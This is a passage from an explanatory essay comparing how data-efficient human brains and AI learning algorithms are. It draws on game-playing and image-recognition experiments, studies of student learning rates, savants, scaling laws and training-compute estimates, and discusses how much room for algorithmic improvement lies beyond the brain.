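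Language models can supply similar knowledge to a machine. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), Six, Panse and colleagues gave a language model a description of a small game and ten recordings of play. The language model wrote a program describing how the game worked, checked it against the recordings and revised it, and a separate planner used the program to choose moves. The system did about as well as DreamerV3, a standard learning program that had played 330 times as many rounds. When the researchers withheld information about what things in the game meant, performance fell, as it had for Dubey's players. The factor of 330 therefore mostly reflects what the language model had already learned from its huge training set, and isn't evidence of a learning algorithm that is 330 times better.

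The same problem affects ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and that players must solve without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so it accounts for practice within the game but not for what the player learned beforehand. At release, people could solve all the games, and the leading AI models scored below 1%. Several generations of stronger models have appeared since, so that gap applies only to the models of early 2026.

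By the figures in *Brain Efficiency*, AlphaZero needed about 100 times as many games of Go to reach the level of a human champion as a professional plays in ten years of training. Cannell estimates that the professional plays 4,000 games a year, or 40,000 in total. For AlphaZero, he counts 100,000 updates of about 4,000 positions each. That is 400 million positions, or about 4 million games at his rate of 100 positions per game. He mistakenly puts the total at 4 million positions, and so concludes that AlphaZero needed about as many games as the professional.

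The factor of 100 doesn't measure the learning algorithms alone either. AlphaZero started with only the rules, while a human professional has teachers, books and records of other people's games. But AlphaZero also learns from the search it does before each move, and Cannell estimates that a person imagines at least ten times fewer positions per move. If imagined positions count as experience, his estimate makes the brain's lead at least ten times larger than it is when only games are counted.

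### Where machines have come closest

None of these experiments shows that a machine can learn from less data than a person who started with comparable priors. The experiments on Atari games and image recognition come closest, and in both the machine probably started with weaker priors than the people did.

In 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned 26 Atari games, each from random weights and with the equivalent of two hours of play. Its median score was slightly higher than that of a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. An earlier program, DQN, had needed about 500 times as much play to do about as well. EfficientZero learned a model of each game, used it to simulate possible futures before acting, and trained repeatedly on stored records of its own play. BBF, a program from 2023, also beat the human average after two hours. It used a larger network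 and reused its stored play many times, without simulating futures.

Imagined practice and repeated passes use computation but no additional data, so by the usual definition these programs were about as data-efficient as the tester over two hours, even without a lifetime of seeing objects move. But two hours may be more practice than people need. *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis et al., 2017) reports that people can learn to play such games well within minutes. If a person needs about ten minutes, the programs used roughly ten times as much play. Hiding familiar cues slowed Dubey's players by a similar factor, so priors alone might explain the difference, although the games weren't the same.

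The ratio looks even better for the machine in image recognition. In ImageNet, a program has to sort about a million photographs into 1,000 categories, some as obscure as "gyromitra", a kind of mushroom. According to *Brain Efficiency*, people who study the categories can include the right one among five guesses about 95% of the time. By 2021 a large network could match them using labels for only a tenth of the photographs, or about 100 per category. At a second or two per picture, a person could look through those 100,000 photographs in a working week. The network had also learned from the unlabelled photographs, but a person sees perhaps a billion images in 32 years, about 1,000 times as many as ImageNet contains.

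People also use those billion images to learn to catch a ball, read facial expressions and find their way home, but ImageNet doesn't test these skills. The network trained on each photograph many times and used weight sharing, which the brain has no known way to do. A fairer test would train a machine on a child's visual experience and then test it on everything the child can do with that experience.

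## Differences in learning ability among people

People's brains share nearly the same design, differ little in size and run on about the same 20 watts. Yet some people learn calculus at 13 and others never manage it. If the difference lies in how well their brains learn, better learning doesn't require extra hardware, and the average brain falls some way short of the best learning possible. Davidson and colleagues give the "significant variation between humans" as one reason they expect algorithms much better than the brain's, but they don't say how large the variation is. The argument works only if people differ a lot in how well they learn, and such differences can be hard to tell apart from differences in what people already know.

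### How fast students improve with practice

*An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.3 million answers that 6,946 students had given to educational software. The researchers had hoped to identify fast learners and find out what made them fast. The 27 datasets covered mathematics, science and language courses from late elementary school to college. Students had usually been taught or had read about a topic before they practised it, and the software gave feedback on their mistakes.

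The researchers divided each course into small skills, such as knowing to multiply before subtracting, and fitted a straight line to each student's progress:

log odds of a correct answer = starting knowledge + learning rate × earlier attempts at that skill

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong, so 50% correct is 0 and 80% is about 1.39. The typical student began at 65% and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%.

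Students differed widely in where they started. A student at the 25th percentile of initial performance got 55% right at first and needed 13 attempts to reach 80%, while one at the 75th percentile got 75% right and needed fewer than four. When the researchers ranked students by learning rate instead, a student at the 25th percentile gained 1.7 percentage points per attempt and needed about eight attempts, while one at the 75th gained 2.6 and needed about seven. Each attempt is a unit of experience, so this learning rate is close to a measure of data efficiency, and people seem to differ in it much less than the argument from human variation requires.

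*Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, by Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, reports a similar result from more than 15,000 students in six mathematics topics. The gap between the same two positions was between 4% and 26% of the average learning rate. All three researchers work for the company that makes the software. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* also reports only small differences in learning rate among college chemistry students.

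### Problems with the measurement

All of these students had good guidance. In The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner*, Koedinger said that learning rates probably differ more when students work alone on paper, because some are better at checking their work and seeking help. The amount of variation also depends on the courses chosen. Learning rates varied more than twice as much in the language courses, which rely heavily on memory, as in mathematics.

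The estimated spread in learning rates also depends on which attempts researchers count. Gains usually shrink with practice, so a straight line fitted to 100 attempts is flatter than one fitted to the first five. Some software also moves students on once they have mastered a skill, so the fastest learners have the shortest records. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) refitted the model using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets where this was possible, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting knowledge hardly changed.

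Their typical figures suggest an average learning rate of about 0.126, with a standard deviation of about 0.055. A student at the 75th percentile would then learn about 1.8 times as fast as one at the 25th. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from slightly different groups of courses, but it fits Skycak's claim in *Critique of Paper* that the real gap is between 1.5 and 2 times and hardly deserves to be called a regularity.

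Skycak, who has taught mathematics to accelerated classes, also objects, more seriously, that the model counts what students learn from a lesson as starting knowledge. Two students may know equally little before the lesson, but one understands it at once and starts practice at 75% accuracy, while the other half-understands it and starts at 55%. Koedinger and colleagues think most head starts come from earlier experience, such as learning about fractions while making pancakes. Because their records begin after the lesson, they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

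Skycak's own example is a boy called M, who got the top grade in an advanced calculus exam after about 400 practice problems. A class that Skycak taught did about 4,000 problems and averaged 3.6 out of 5. The apparent tenfold difference in data efficiency comes from comparing one boy with five other students, two of whom also got the top grade. Nobody tested whether they needed all 4,000, and M had already spent three years discussing mathematics with Skycak every weekend.

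Some kinds of learning may vary very little. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* describes four experiments in which people picked up patterns of movement without trying to. Everyone learned, but nobody was consistently better than the others. The same people differed clearly in processing speed and in working memory (how much a person can hold in mind at once). One possible explanation is that synapses change by much the same rule in everyone, and that people differ more in the information they can supply to it. However, the experiments covered only one kind of task and could have missed rare talents.

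### Larger gaps in speed and output

Studies that measure time or achievement usually find larger differences. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, 36 people took an online Python course, and the fastest went through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. The faster learners also wrote more accurate programs afterwards. Chess players vary more. In a 2007 study of Argentine players by Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli, one reached master level after about 3,000 hours of practice and another needed more than 23,000, by the players' own estimates.

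The best-known figure for working programmers comes from a 1960s experiment in which the slowest took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug a program. This ratio compares the two extremes of a small group, and according to a later reanalysis, the two worked under different conditions. Scientific output is even more unequal. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that for every 100 scientists who published one paper, about 25 published two and only one published ten.

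Such gaps in output can come from much smaller differences in ability. The physicist William Shockley pointed out in 1957 that publishing a paper takes several separate abilities, such as choosing a good problem, recognizing a result and writing it up. If success depends on eight abilities multiplied together, someone who is 50% better at each will produce about 26 times as much (1.5^8). Famous scientists also attract more money and better colleagues. Differences in the number of papers people publish are therefore much larger than differences in how well they learn.

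### Brain size, genes and schooling

Differences in brain size explain little of the variation in ability. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.28 between brain volume and intelligence test scores in 18,426 British adults, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Earlier estimates ranged from 0.24 to 0.39, and the highest came from studies that used better tests. Because estimates disagreed, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) compiled the largest analysis until then, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, which covered 86 studies and more than 26,000 people.

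A correlation of 0.28 means that brain volume accounts for about 8% of the variation in IQ scores. People whose brains are one standard deviation (roughly 10%) larger than average score about four points higher. Men have larger brains than women on average but score about the same. This supports the claim that better performance doesn't require a much larger brain. But brains of equal volume can still differ in hardware, such as in their wiring or in how quickly they carry signals.

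Twin studies suggest that genes account for half or more of the variation in adults' test scores, at least in rich countries. Most of this comes from thousands of common variants with tiny effects. Rare harmful mutations, which everyone carries, also contribute, and the worst can cause severe intellectual disability. Natural selection removes these mutations slowly while new ones keep appearing, so an unusually able person may owe part of that ability to having fewer of them. To that extent, differences between people show how well the brain's existing design works with fewer faults, and are poor evidence that a different design would be better.

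Each year of schooling raises IQ scores by roughly one to five points. Average scores also rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the 20th century, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Motivation mostly affects how much people practise, which changes their data rather than their learning algorithm.

### Adding up every favourable variant

The physicist Stephen Hsu has used the many small genetic effects to argue that minds far beyond any human who has lived are possible. Suppose that 10,000 variants each make an equal difference to intelligence, and that a coin toss decides whether a person gets the better version of each. The average person then has 5,000 of the better versions, and:

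standard deviation = √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50

Someone with all 10,000 favorable genetic variants would have 5,000 more than average, which is 100 standard deviations. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, that is 1,500 points above the average of 100. Hsu's own rough figure was more than 1,000. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and the luckiest of that many people would be less than seven standard deviations above average.

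The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the variants' effects keep adding up. Researchers estimate each variant's effect in people who are fairly ordinary in most other respects, and almost any relationship looks like a straight line within that range. Height also depends on thousands of variants, and its standard deviation is about 7 centimetres, so the same calculation predicts a person nearly 9 metres tall, whose bones and heart couldn't support a body that size. Variants that each help the brain could also be harmful in combination. A few that enlarge it slightly may be useful, but a thousand might make the head too big for birth.

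Hsu can fairly reply that breeders have pushed traits well outside their original range. In an experiment that began in Illinois in 1896, selection eventually raised the oil content of maize from about 5% to about 20%. People with abilities well beyond the historical range may therefore be biologically possible. But unlike oil content, IQ has no natural scale. An IQ score reflects a person's rank among other people, so nobody can say what a score of 1,600 would mean, or how much less data someone with that score would need to learn physics.

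### Kim Peek and John von Neumann

Memory savants seem to show how much an ordinary-sized brain can hold. Scientific American's *Inside the Mind of a Savant* reports that Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, had learned 9,000 books by heart and read each page in eight to ten seconds. National Geographic's *He remembers nothing. She remembers everything* reports that he was said to have memorized nearly 12,000. Neither article describes a controlled test of how many books he had memorized.

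Peek's memory was clearly extraordinary, but his reported speed is a reason to doubt that he stored every page word for word. At 1 bit per character, a 300-word page contains about 1,800 bits, so memorizing it in nine seconds means absorbing 200 bits a second. The record for memorizing a shuffled pack of cards works out at 18 bits a second. Even 9,000 complete books of 300 pages would take up only about 0.6 gigabytes at this level of compression. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes put them at about 3 gigabytes, which would still have fitted within his original limit of 10 gigabytes for a whole brain.

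Peek's memory came with severe disabilities. He couldn't button his clothes or explain common proverbs, and when his father asked him to lower his voice in a restaurant, he slid down in his chair. His overall IQ score was 87, but his scores on parts of the test ranged from far below average to far above it. He also lacked a corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that normally joins the two halves of the brain, but some people without one have no unusual abilities or problems.

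Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian journalist who could recall long strings of nonsense syllables years later, had similar difficulties. *Hyper memory, synaesthesia, savants Luria and Borges revisited* describes his severe problems with categories, abstraction and metaphor. Some details of the case are uncertain. Shereshevsky and Alexander Luria, the psychologist who studied him, gave different accounts of when they met and how old Shereshevsky was, according to an article quoted in *The Mystery of Solomon Shereshevsky*.

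*Explaining and inducing savant skills* proposes that everyone has savant skills, but that the brain normally keeps raw detail out of awareness and passes on only an interpretation of it. If so, savants gain access to detail by losing some of the processing that makes it useful. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the general point that a learner that records every example exactly may be slower to find the pattern the examples share. An excellent memory therefore isn't necessarily a sign of a better learning algorithm.

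Von Neumann is a better example, because he combined a remarkable memory with original work in mathematics, quantum mechanics, economics and computing. Many stories about his mind come from admirers. His colleague Herman Goldstine, for instance, recalled asking him how *A Tale of Two Cities* began and having to stop him after many minutes of recitation. Von Neumann also had excellent tutors, hired by his wealthy family, and he is remembered because he was the most striking of a very large number of mathematicians. However, his published work is not in doubt, and his brain presumably used about as much energy as anyone else's, which is enough to show that the average brain falls well short of what a human brain can do.

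### What a given spread is worth

Estimates of the room for improvement are in orders of magnitude, so the differences between people need to be converted to the same scale. A twofold difference in learning rate is about 0.3 orders of magnitude (log₁₀(2)).

| People compared | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Slower and faster students, by attempts needed (Koedinger and colleagues) | 1.14 | 0.06 |
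| Slower and faster students, first ten attempts (from Lee and colleagues' figures) | About 1.8 | 0.26 |
| Slowest and fastest Python learners | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Chess players' hours to reach master level | About 8 | 0.9 |
| Skycak's class and M, by problems solved | 10 | 1 |

The low end of the improvement that Davidson and colleagues propose is a factor of 10,000, or more than 13 doublings. They expect some of it to come from better data, so it isn't directly comparable to the differences among people in the table, but even the largest ratio there covers only a quarter of those doublings. The ratios also reflect prior knowledge, working memory and teaching, not just the learning algorithm, and the larger ones rest on the weakest evidence.

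These ratios could also understate the differences that matter most. If someone would never have found von Neumann's results, however long they studied, no ratio of learning rates describes the gap. A modest advantage in data efficiency might make a whole class of problems solvable. If so, even a tenfold improvement over the brain would be very important.

Differences among people can't show how much better than the brain a learning algorithm could be, because everyone has a version of the same design. The fastest sprinters run at about 12 metres a second, perhaps twice as fast as an ordinary healthy adult. This shows that ordinary adults are below the limit for human legs, but nobody could have used it to predict how fast cars would go. For the same reason, the narrow spread in learning rates that Koedinger and colleagues found is not evidence that the brain is close to the limit. If everyone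 inherits the same learning rule, they will learn at similar rates whether the rule is excellent or mediocre.

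## Dividing the gap into algorithm, hardware, priors and data

By adolescence a person has met between 10 million and 100 million words, according to Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*. Leading language models train on tens of trillions of tokens. For a model that trains on 30 trillion tokens, at three-quarters of a word per token, the ratio to the higher human figure is:

30 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 100 million = 225,000

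With the lower human figure, the ratio is over 2 million. Algorithm, hardware, priors and data all contribute to this gap of five to six orders of magnitude. Saldaña Ulloa treats such comparisons as rough illustrations, partly because web pages differ from speech to children.

Word counts understate the difficulty of the child's task in one respect, because a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound, while a model receives clean text already divided into letters and words.

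### Counting something other than words

Yann LeCun calculates that a child takes in about 1e15 bytes through the eyes by the age of four. That is about eight times as much data as a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, which come to 1.2e14 bytes at four bytes per token. Most of the visual data is nearly useless for learning because each moment's view is much like the last. The brain is therefore more data-efficient than a count of all these bytes suggests, though less so than a count of words alone suggests.

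Cannell uses an intermediate measure in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He estimates that people think at about 10 tokens a second, or 10 billion tokens in a lifetime.

| What is counted | Person | Model | Model ÷ person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by adolescence | 1e8 | 2.25e13 | 225,000 |
| Bits of deliberate behaviour in 32 years, against bits of compressed text | 1e10 | 1.2e14 | 12,000 |
| Tokens at the speed of thought in 32 years | 1e10 | 3e13 | 3,000 |
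| Operations in 32 years, against Grok 4's training | 1e24 | 5e26 | 500 |
| Bytes through the eyes by age four, against bytes of text | 1e15 | 1.2e14 | 0.12 |

The ratio also depends on what each learner can do at the end. A leading model writes in dozens of languages and answers questions on law, medicine and chemistry. Suppose a person needed 100 million words for each of 100 languages and 10 million words, or about 100 books, for each of 1,000 subjects. The total would be 20 billion words, which reduces the ratio from 225,000 to about 1,100. This favors the model, because a second language is easier to learn than a first and many subjects overlap.

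Byrnes's guess about GPT-3 gives a similar adjustment. GPT-3 trained on about 2,000 times as many words as a teenager has encountered. Byrnes thinks it knows about 100 times as many facts and words as a person, which would mean it needed only about 20 times as much text per fact or word learned. This comparison leaves out reasoning, which GPT-3 did much less well than a person.

### Inherited and learned priors

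A child's inherited priors make the brain's learning rule look better than it is. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich attribute the whole gap of six orders of magnitude to prior knowledge. Their network, trained beforehand only on invented languages, learned more than the statistics of text. After 8,192 examples, it usually identified the larger of two three-digit numbers. It was right 97% of the time when one number was twice the other but only 68% when they were close, and children also find close numbers harder to compare.

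This is good evidence that a general prior can prepare a learner for very different material. It is weak evidence about the size of a child's prior, because the network didn't become fluent and children don't need thousands of examples to compare two numbers.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gives stronger evidence of what priors can do. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which leading models scored below 1% in March. He adds that the model has become more efficient at learning to handle new environments. So a machine can now learn some new tasks from about as little experience as a person, after an enormous amount of training that plays the part of a person's evolution and childhood. Nobody has found a way to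 give a machine an equally good prior without training it on trillions of tokens.

### Sight, touch and the order of lessons

Seeing and touching things should also make words easier for a child to learn, which would make the brain's learning rule look better than it is. But pictures have not reliably helped the models in BabyLM, and *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports that they can lower grammar scores.

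These experiments may, however, understate the benefit of sight. Captions count towards the limit of 100 million words, so a model trained with pictures reads less ordinary text than one trained without them. *Loop Before You Leap* finds signs that this change in the text, and in how the model receives it, causes much of the drop in grammar. Touch is even harder to test, because there is no large record of what children feel.

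Parents also choose what to say and when. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trained models on the speech that individual children heard, cites evidence that children learn more from complex sentences and a varied vocabulary. A wider mix of speakers may matter less. When *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) combined speech from several children's homes without increasing the total amount, the models became better at predicting what other families said, but their grammar improved less clearly.

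The order of training examples can have a huge effect in artificial tasks. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a network on arithmetic that wraps around after 9,973, as hours on a clock wrap around after 12. The training set contained 0.3% of the possible problems. When the problems came in the same order on every pass, the network reached 99.5% accuracy on new problems within 500 to 700 passes. When the order changed on every pass, its accuracy was still 0.3% after 5,000 passes.

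LeDoux explains that each example changes the network slightly, which alters what it learns from the next one. These effects can add up if the order of examples is fixed, but mostly cancel if it changes. He thinks something similar explains much of the human advantage, since a child hears about a ball, sees the ball and then hears about it again.

The experiment is a poor model of childhood, though. One of the successful orders was random and stayed the same on every pass, so it wasn't a planned set of lessons. Children also never live through the same sequence of experiences 500 times. Earlier researchers ran thousands of experiments on ordering examples, many of them from easy to hard, and found only marginal benefits on clean data.

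### A larger network and repeated practice

A brain has far more connections than a language model, and larger networks usually learn more from each example. This is an advantage of hardware, though it can look like a better algorithm. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 language models. For a network with N parameters trained on D tokens:

avoidable error = 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

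The first term is the error from having too small a network, and the second is the error from having too little text. If developers divide their computation optimally between network size and text, the second term makes up about 55% of the combined error. An infinitely large network would remove the first term, and could then reach the same combined error with about 8.5 times less text. Size alone therefore explains less than one of the five or six orders of magnitude, at least for networks of this kind. Models that companies keep small and train on extra text to compensate would gain more from unlimited size.

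Brains also replay experiences. When a rat rests after running through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire again in the same sequence, several times faster than during the run. Rats learned more slowly when researchers interrupted this replay. Replay needs no extra data, so it counts as part of the algorithm.

Nobody knows how many times a child's brain replays a sentence. For language models, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times helped almost as much as training on new text. The benefit then faded, and by their formula no amount of repetition helps more than having about 16 times as much text. Engineers can easily copy the brain's replay by training on the same text repeatedly, and they already do so in BabyLM.

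### Whether the brain is undertrained

The DeepMind formula also suggests that people don't live long enough to make full use of their brains. The best balance between size and data was about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 1e14 synapses counts as a parameter and a person takes in 10 tokens a second:

1e14 × 20 ÷ 10 = 2e14 seconds, or about 6 million years

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* credits this argument to the researcher Carl Shulman. Early humans would have died long before completing such lengthy training, so evolution did not favor brains that needed it. Cannell adds that synapses take fairly few of a brain's resources, while time to learn is scarce. The argument would explain why training an AI takes so much more computation, relative to a year of use, than training a person does.

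It would also leave machines much room for improvement. By the formula, a network with 1e14 parameters trained on 10 billion tokens is no better than one with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 80 billion. The smaller network needs eight times as much data but only about 1/7,000 as much computation.

That result is hard to believe, however. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and eight lifetimes of reading would not have made it the equal of an adult. The formula describes only how well one type of network predicts text. Similarly, Byrnes thinks the cortex learns so differently from language models that the formula is unlikely to apply to it even approximately.

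The first of his two other doubts is that the brain's memory may be far smaller than its synapse count suggests. If its 10 gigabytes of knowledge counted as 10 billion parameters, the ideal training would take about 630 years instead of 6 million. That is still 20 times the 32 years in the usual estimate, so the brain would be undertrained, but much less severely. The ideal training time would be longer if spare capacity counted as well as stored knowledge.

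Byrnes also doubts the argument because people who practise a skill for years often stop improving, which is odd if their main problem is a lack of experience. He admits that ageing makes this evidence hard to interpret. He sees some truth in the argument but doubts that it is most of the explanation. That seems right, since the argument's largest numbers all depend on applying a formula for language models to a brain.

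### Hinton's suggestion

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, suggested that it might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, works backward from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Hinton pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and large language models have at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 holds hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. If "hundreds" means 300, GPT-4 holds 30,000 times as much knowledge per connection as the brain does.

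Data efficiency is a different measure from knowledge per connection, however. Cannell thinks GPT-4 may have trained on 1,000 lifetimes of experience. If it learned 300 times as much as a person from 1,000 times as much data, it learned about 30% as much per token.

Some of the brain's extra connections are duplicates or spare capacity, and others may save computation. Cannell's example is a computer model of a three-dimensional scene. A compact neural network can store the whole scene, but it has to use all its parameters to compute the colour of one point. A large lookup table takes up much more space but finds the colour in a few steps. He thinks the brain is more like the table. If so, packing more knowledge into each connection would not necessarily make the brain a better learner.

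Hinton noted in 2014 that the brain has about 1e14 synapses and lives for about 1e9 seconds, or about 100,000 synapses for each second of experience. A good learning algorithm for a brain would get as much as possible from each experience, even if that took a great many synapses. Language models have mostly had the opposite problem, with plenty of text and a limited number of parameters.

Hinton's suggestion would be more convincing if the brain had no good way to work out which synapses caused an error. Biologists long doubted that it could do anything like backpropagation, because nerve fibres carry signals in one direction and a neuron has no obvious way to learn its share of the blame. Recent experiments have weakened that objection:

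- Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues reported in 2023 on mice that learned to control an image with the activity of a few neurons. Firing by some of these neurons moved the image towards the goal, and firing by others moved it away. Signals in the neurons' dendrites differed between the two groups, as they should if each neuron receives its own instructions.
- William Wright, Takaki Komiyama and colleagues found in 2025 that synapses on different branches of the same neuron followed different rules while mice learned to press a lever.
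- Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues simulated a method in 2024 in which neurons first settle into the activity they should have produced, and synapses then change to make that activity more likely. It learned better than backpropagation in several situations that animals face, such as having few examples.

The brain's rule therefore seems more precise than strengthening any synapse whose two cells fire together. But the mouse experiments didn't measure how much data the rule saves, and Song's networks were far smaller than a brain. People most want to know how much of the gap comes from the learning rule, but no experiment has measured it.

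### A lifetime of computation and a training run

The gap in computation is smaller than the gap in words. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 1e26 FLOP (100 human lifetimes at the central estimate). Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

OpenAI has not published a total for GPT-6 Astra. It did say that this was its largest training run yet and used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, they were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which can each do about 2.5e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If training took three months and used 40% of that speed:

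100,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.4 × 7.8e6 seconds ≈ 8e26 FLOP

A longer run or lower precision could raise this to a few times 1e27 FLOP. As a check, Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives that figure as the monthly capacity of the largest site at the end of 2025. At 2e25 FLOP per run, three months there would provide at least 1.2e27 FLOP. So GPT-6 Astra probably used about 1,000 human lifetimes of computation, though the ratio could be between 10 and 100,000 given Carlsmith's range for the brain.

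For language alone, the difference may be smaller. Cannell estimates that the brain's language areas perform at most about 1e22 operations in 30 years, while GPT-3's training took 3e23. GPT-3 therefore used about 30 times as much compute, but almost 1,000 times as much data. He concludes that the brain probably trades some compute efficiency for the ability to learn from less data.

The size of the gap also depends on the breadth of what is learned. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and its knowledge covers far more subjects than anyone could study. If 1,000 lifetimes of computation produced the knowledge of several hundred specialists, the brain's advantage per subject would be small. But a person also learns to walk, cook and judge other people's moods, most of which the training run didn't have to cover.

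### From lifetime learning to the limit

Davidson and colleagues used the gap in computation as the first step in estimating how far AI software could improve. In February 2025 they guessed that training GPT-6 would take 1e29 FLOP, five orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime. They then added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain, for a total of 9 to 17.

The guess was based on GPT-6 exceeding GPT-4 by the same factor as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2. That pattern had broken by the summer. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each earlier generation was about 100 times larger than the last, but GPT-5 was not. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. At the speed assumed for GPT-6 Astra's training, 1e29 FLOP would take 32 years.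 Using 1e27 instead reduces the first step from five orders of magnitude to three, and the total to between 7 and 15 orders of magnitude.

The part of the gap beyond the brain doesn't depend on GPT-6. Davidson and colleagues argue that better data could contribute to it because the brain is undertrained, people spend little of their time on focused study, and their lessons could be much better. They argue that better algorithms could also contribute because evolution searched blindly, brains have to work within biological limits, and people can share what they know only through language. The February note doesn't divide the 4 to 12 between data and algorithms.

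Davidson has since published a fuller estimate, which adds up seven sources of improvement. One is that people spend only a small share of their lives learning relevant things, which he thinks accounts for a factor of at least 3 to 10. He lowered the top of the range from 12 to 10 orders of magnitude, partly because some of the gains might overlap. A reader then pointed out that his seven upper figures actually added up to 14. Davidson agreed, but kept 10 for his main results.

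He describes the figures as especially speculative, since he got them by asking various people to guess how large each gain could be. He also notes that the largest well-documented improvement in training efficiency at a fixed level of ability is only about two orders of magnitude. That improvement came from a few years of work by people, so it doesn't set an upper limit, but it doesn't support a figure like 10 orders of magnitude either.

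The low end of the range may not require a better learning rule. The DeepMind formula gives nearly four orders of magnitude for undertraining alone, and focused study would add at most one more. If the formula doesn't apply to brains, the undertraining estimate loses its main support, and better algorithms would have to supply most of the four orders of magnitude. The high end requires very large gains from algorithms whether or not the formula applies, and no measurement supports gains of that size.

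### Experiments that could separate the ingredients

The most direct test would combine two learning rules, two network sizes, two sets of starting weights and two kinds of data, and train a model for each of the 16 combinations. Researchers would then measure how much experience each model needed to reach the same score. To test the effect of sight, both kinds of data would have to contain the same sentences, unlike the data in the picture experiments. The ideal data would be a recording of everything one child saw and heard for several years.

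This would separate the ingredients in machines but not in brains, because we can't change a baby's starting weights. Animals allow more control. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood used newborn chicks raised in chambers where the only object they saw was on a screen. In 2023 they trained vision networks on simulated views from inside the same chamber. Both the chicks and the networks learned to recognize the object from new angles. This comes close to giving a brain and a machine the same data, although the chicks still had their inherited priors. Comparing chicks with networks that start from different priors could show how much those inherited priors help the chicks learn.

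Without such experiments, it is tempting to multiply the factors that researchers have estimated separately. Hiding familiar cues in a video game slowed people about tenfold, an unlimited network could save a factor of 8.5 in text, repetition could be worth up to 16, and the illustration of breadth gave 200:

10 × 8.5 × 16 × 200 = 272,000

This is slightly more than the whole gap of 225,000, but the match is a coincidence, so we can't conclude from it that the brain's learning rule has no advantage. The factors come from different tasks and learners, and some are upper limits that no single learner could reach at the same time. For example, a larger network memorizes repeated text sooner, so it gains less from repetition.

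The benefits of different ingredients can also overlap. Suppose a child needs 1,000 examples to learn what "ball" means, and either an inherited tendency to assume that words name whole objects or a parent who points would cut this to 100. If both rule out the same mistakes, a child with both still needs about 100 examples, not 10. Other ingredients work only in combination. For example, a picture of a ball doesn't help a learner that can't tell the ball from the carpet. Testing the picture and the ability to pick out objects separately would then show no benefit from either, although together they might save most of the examples.
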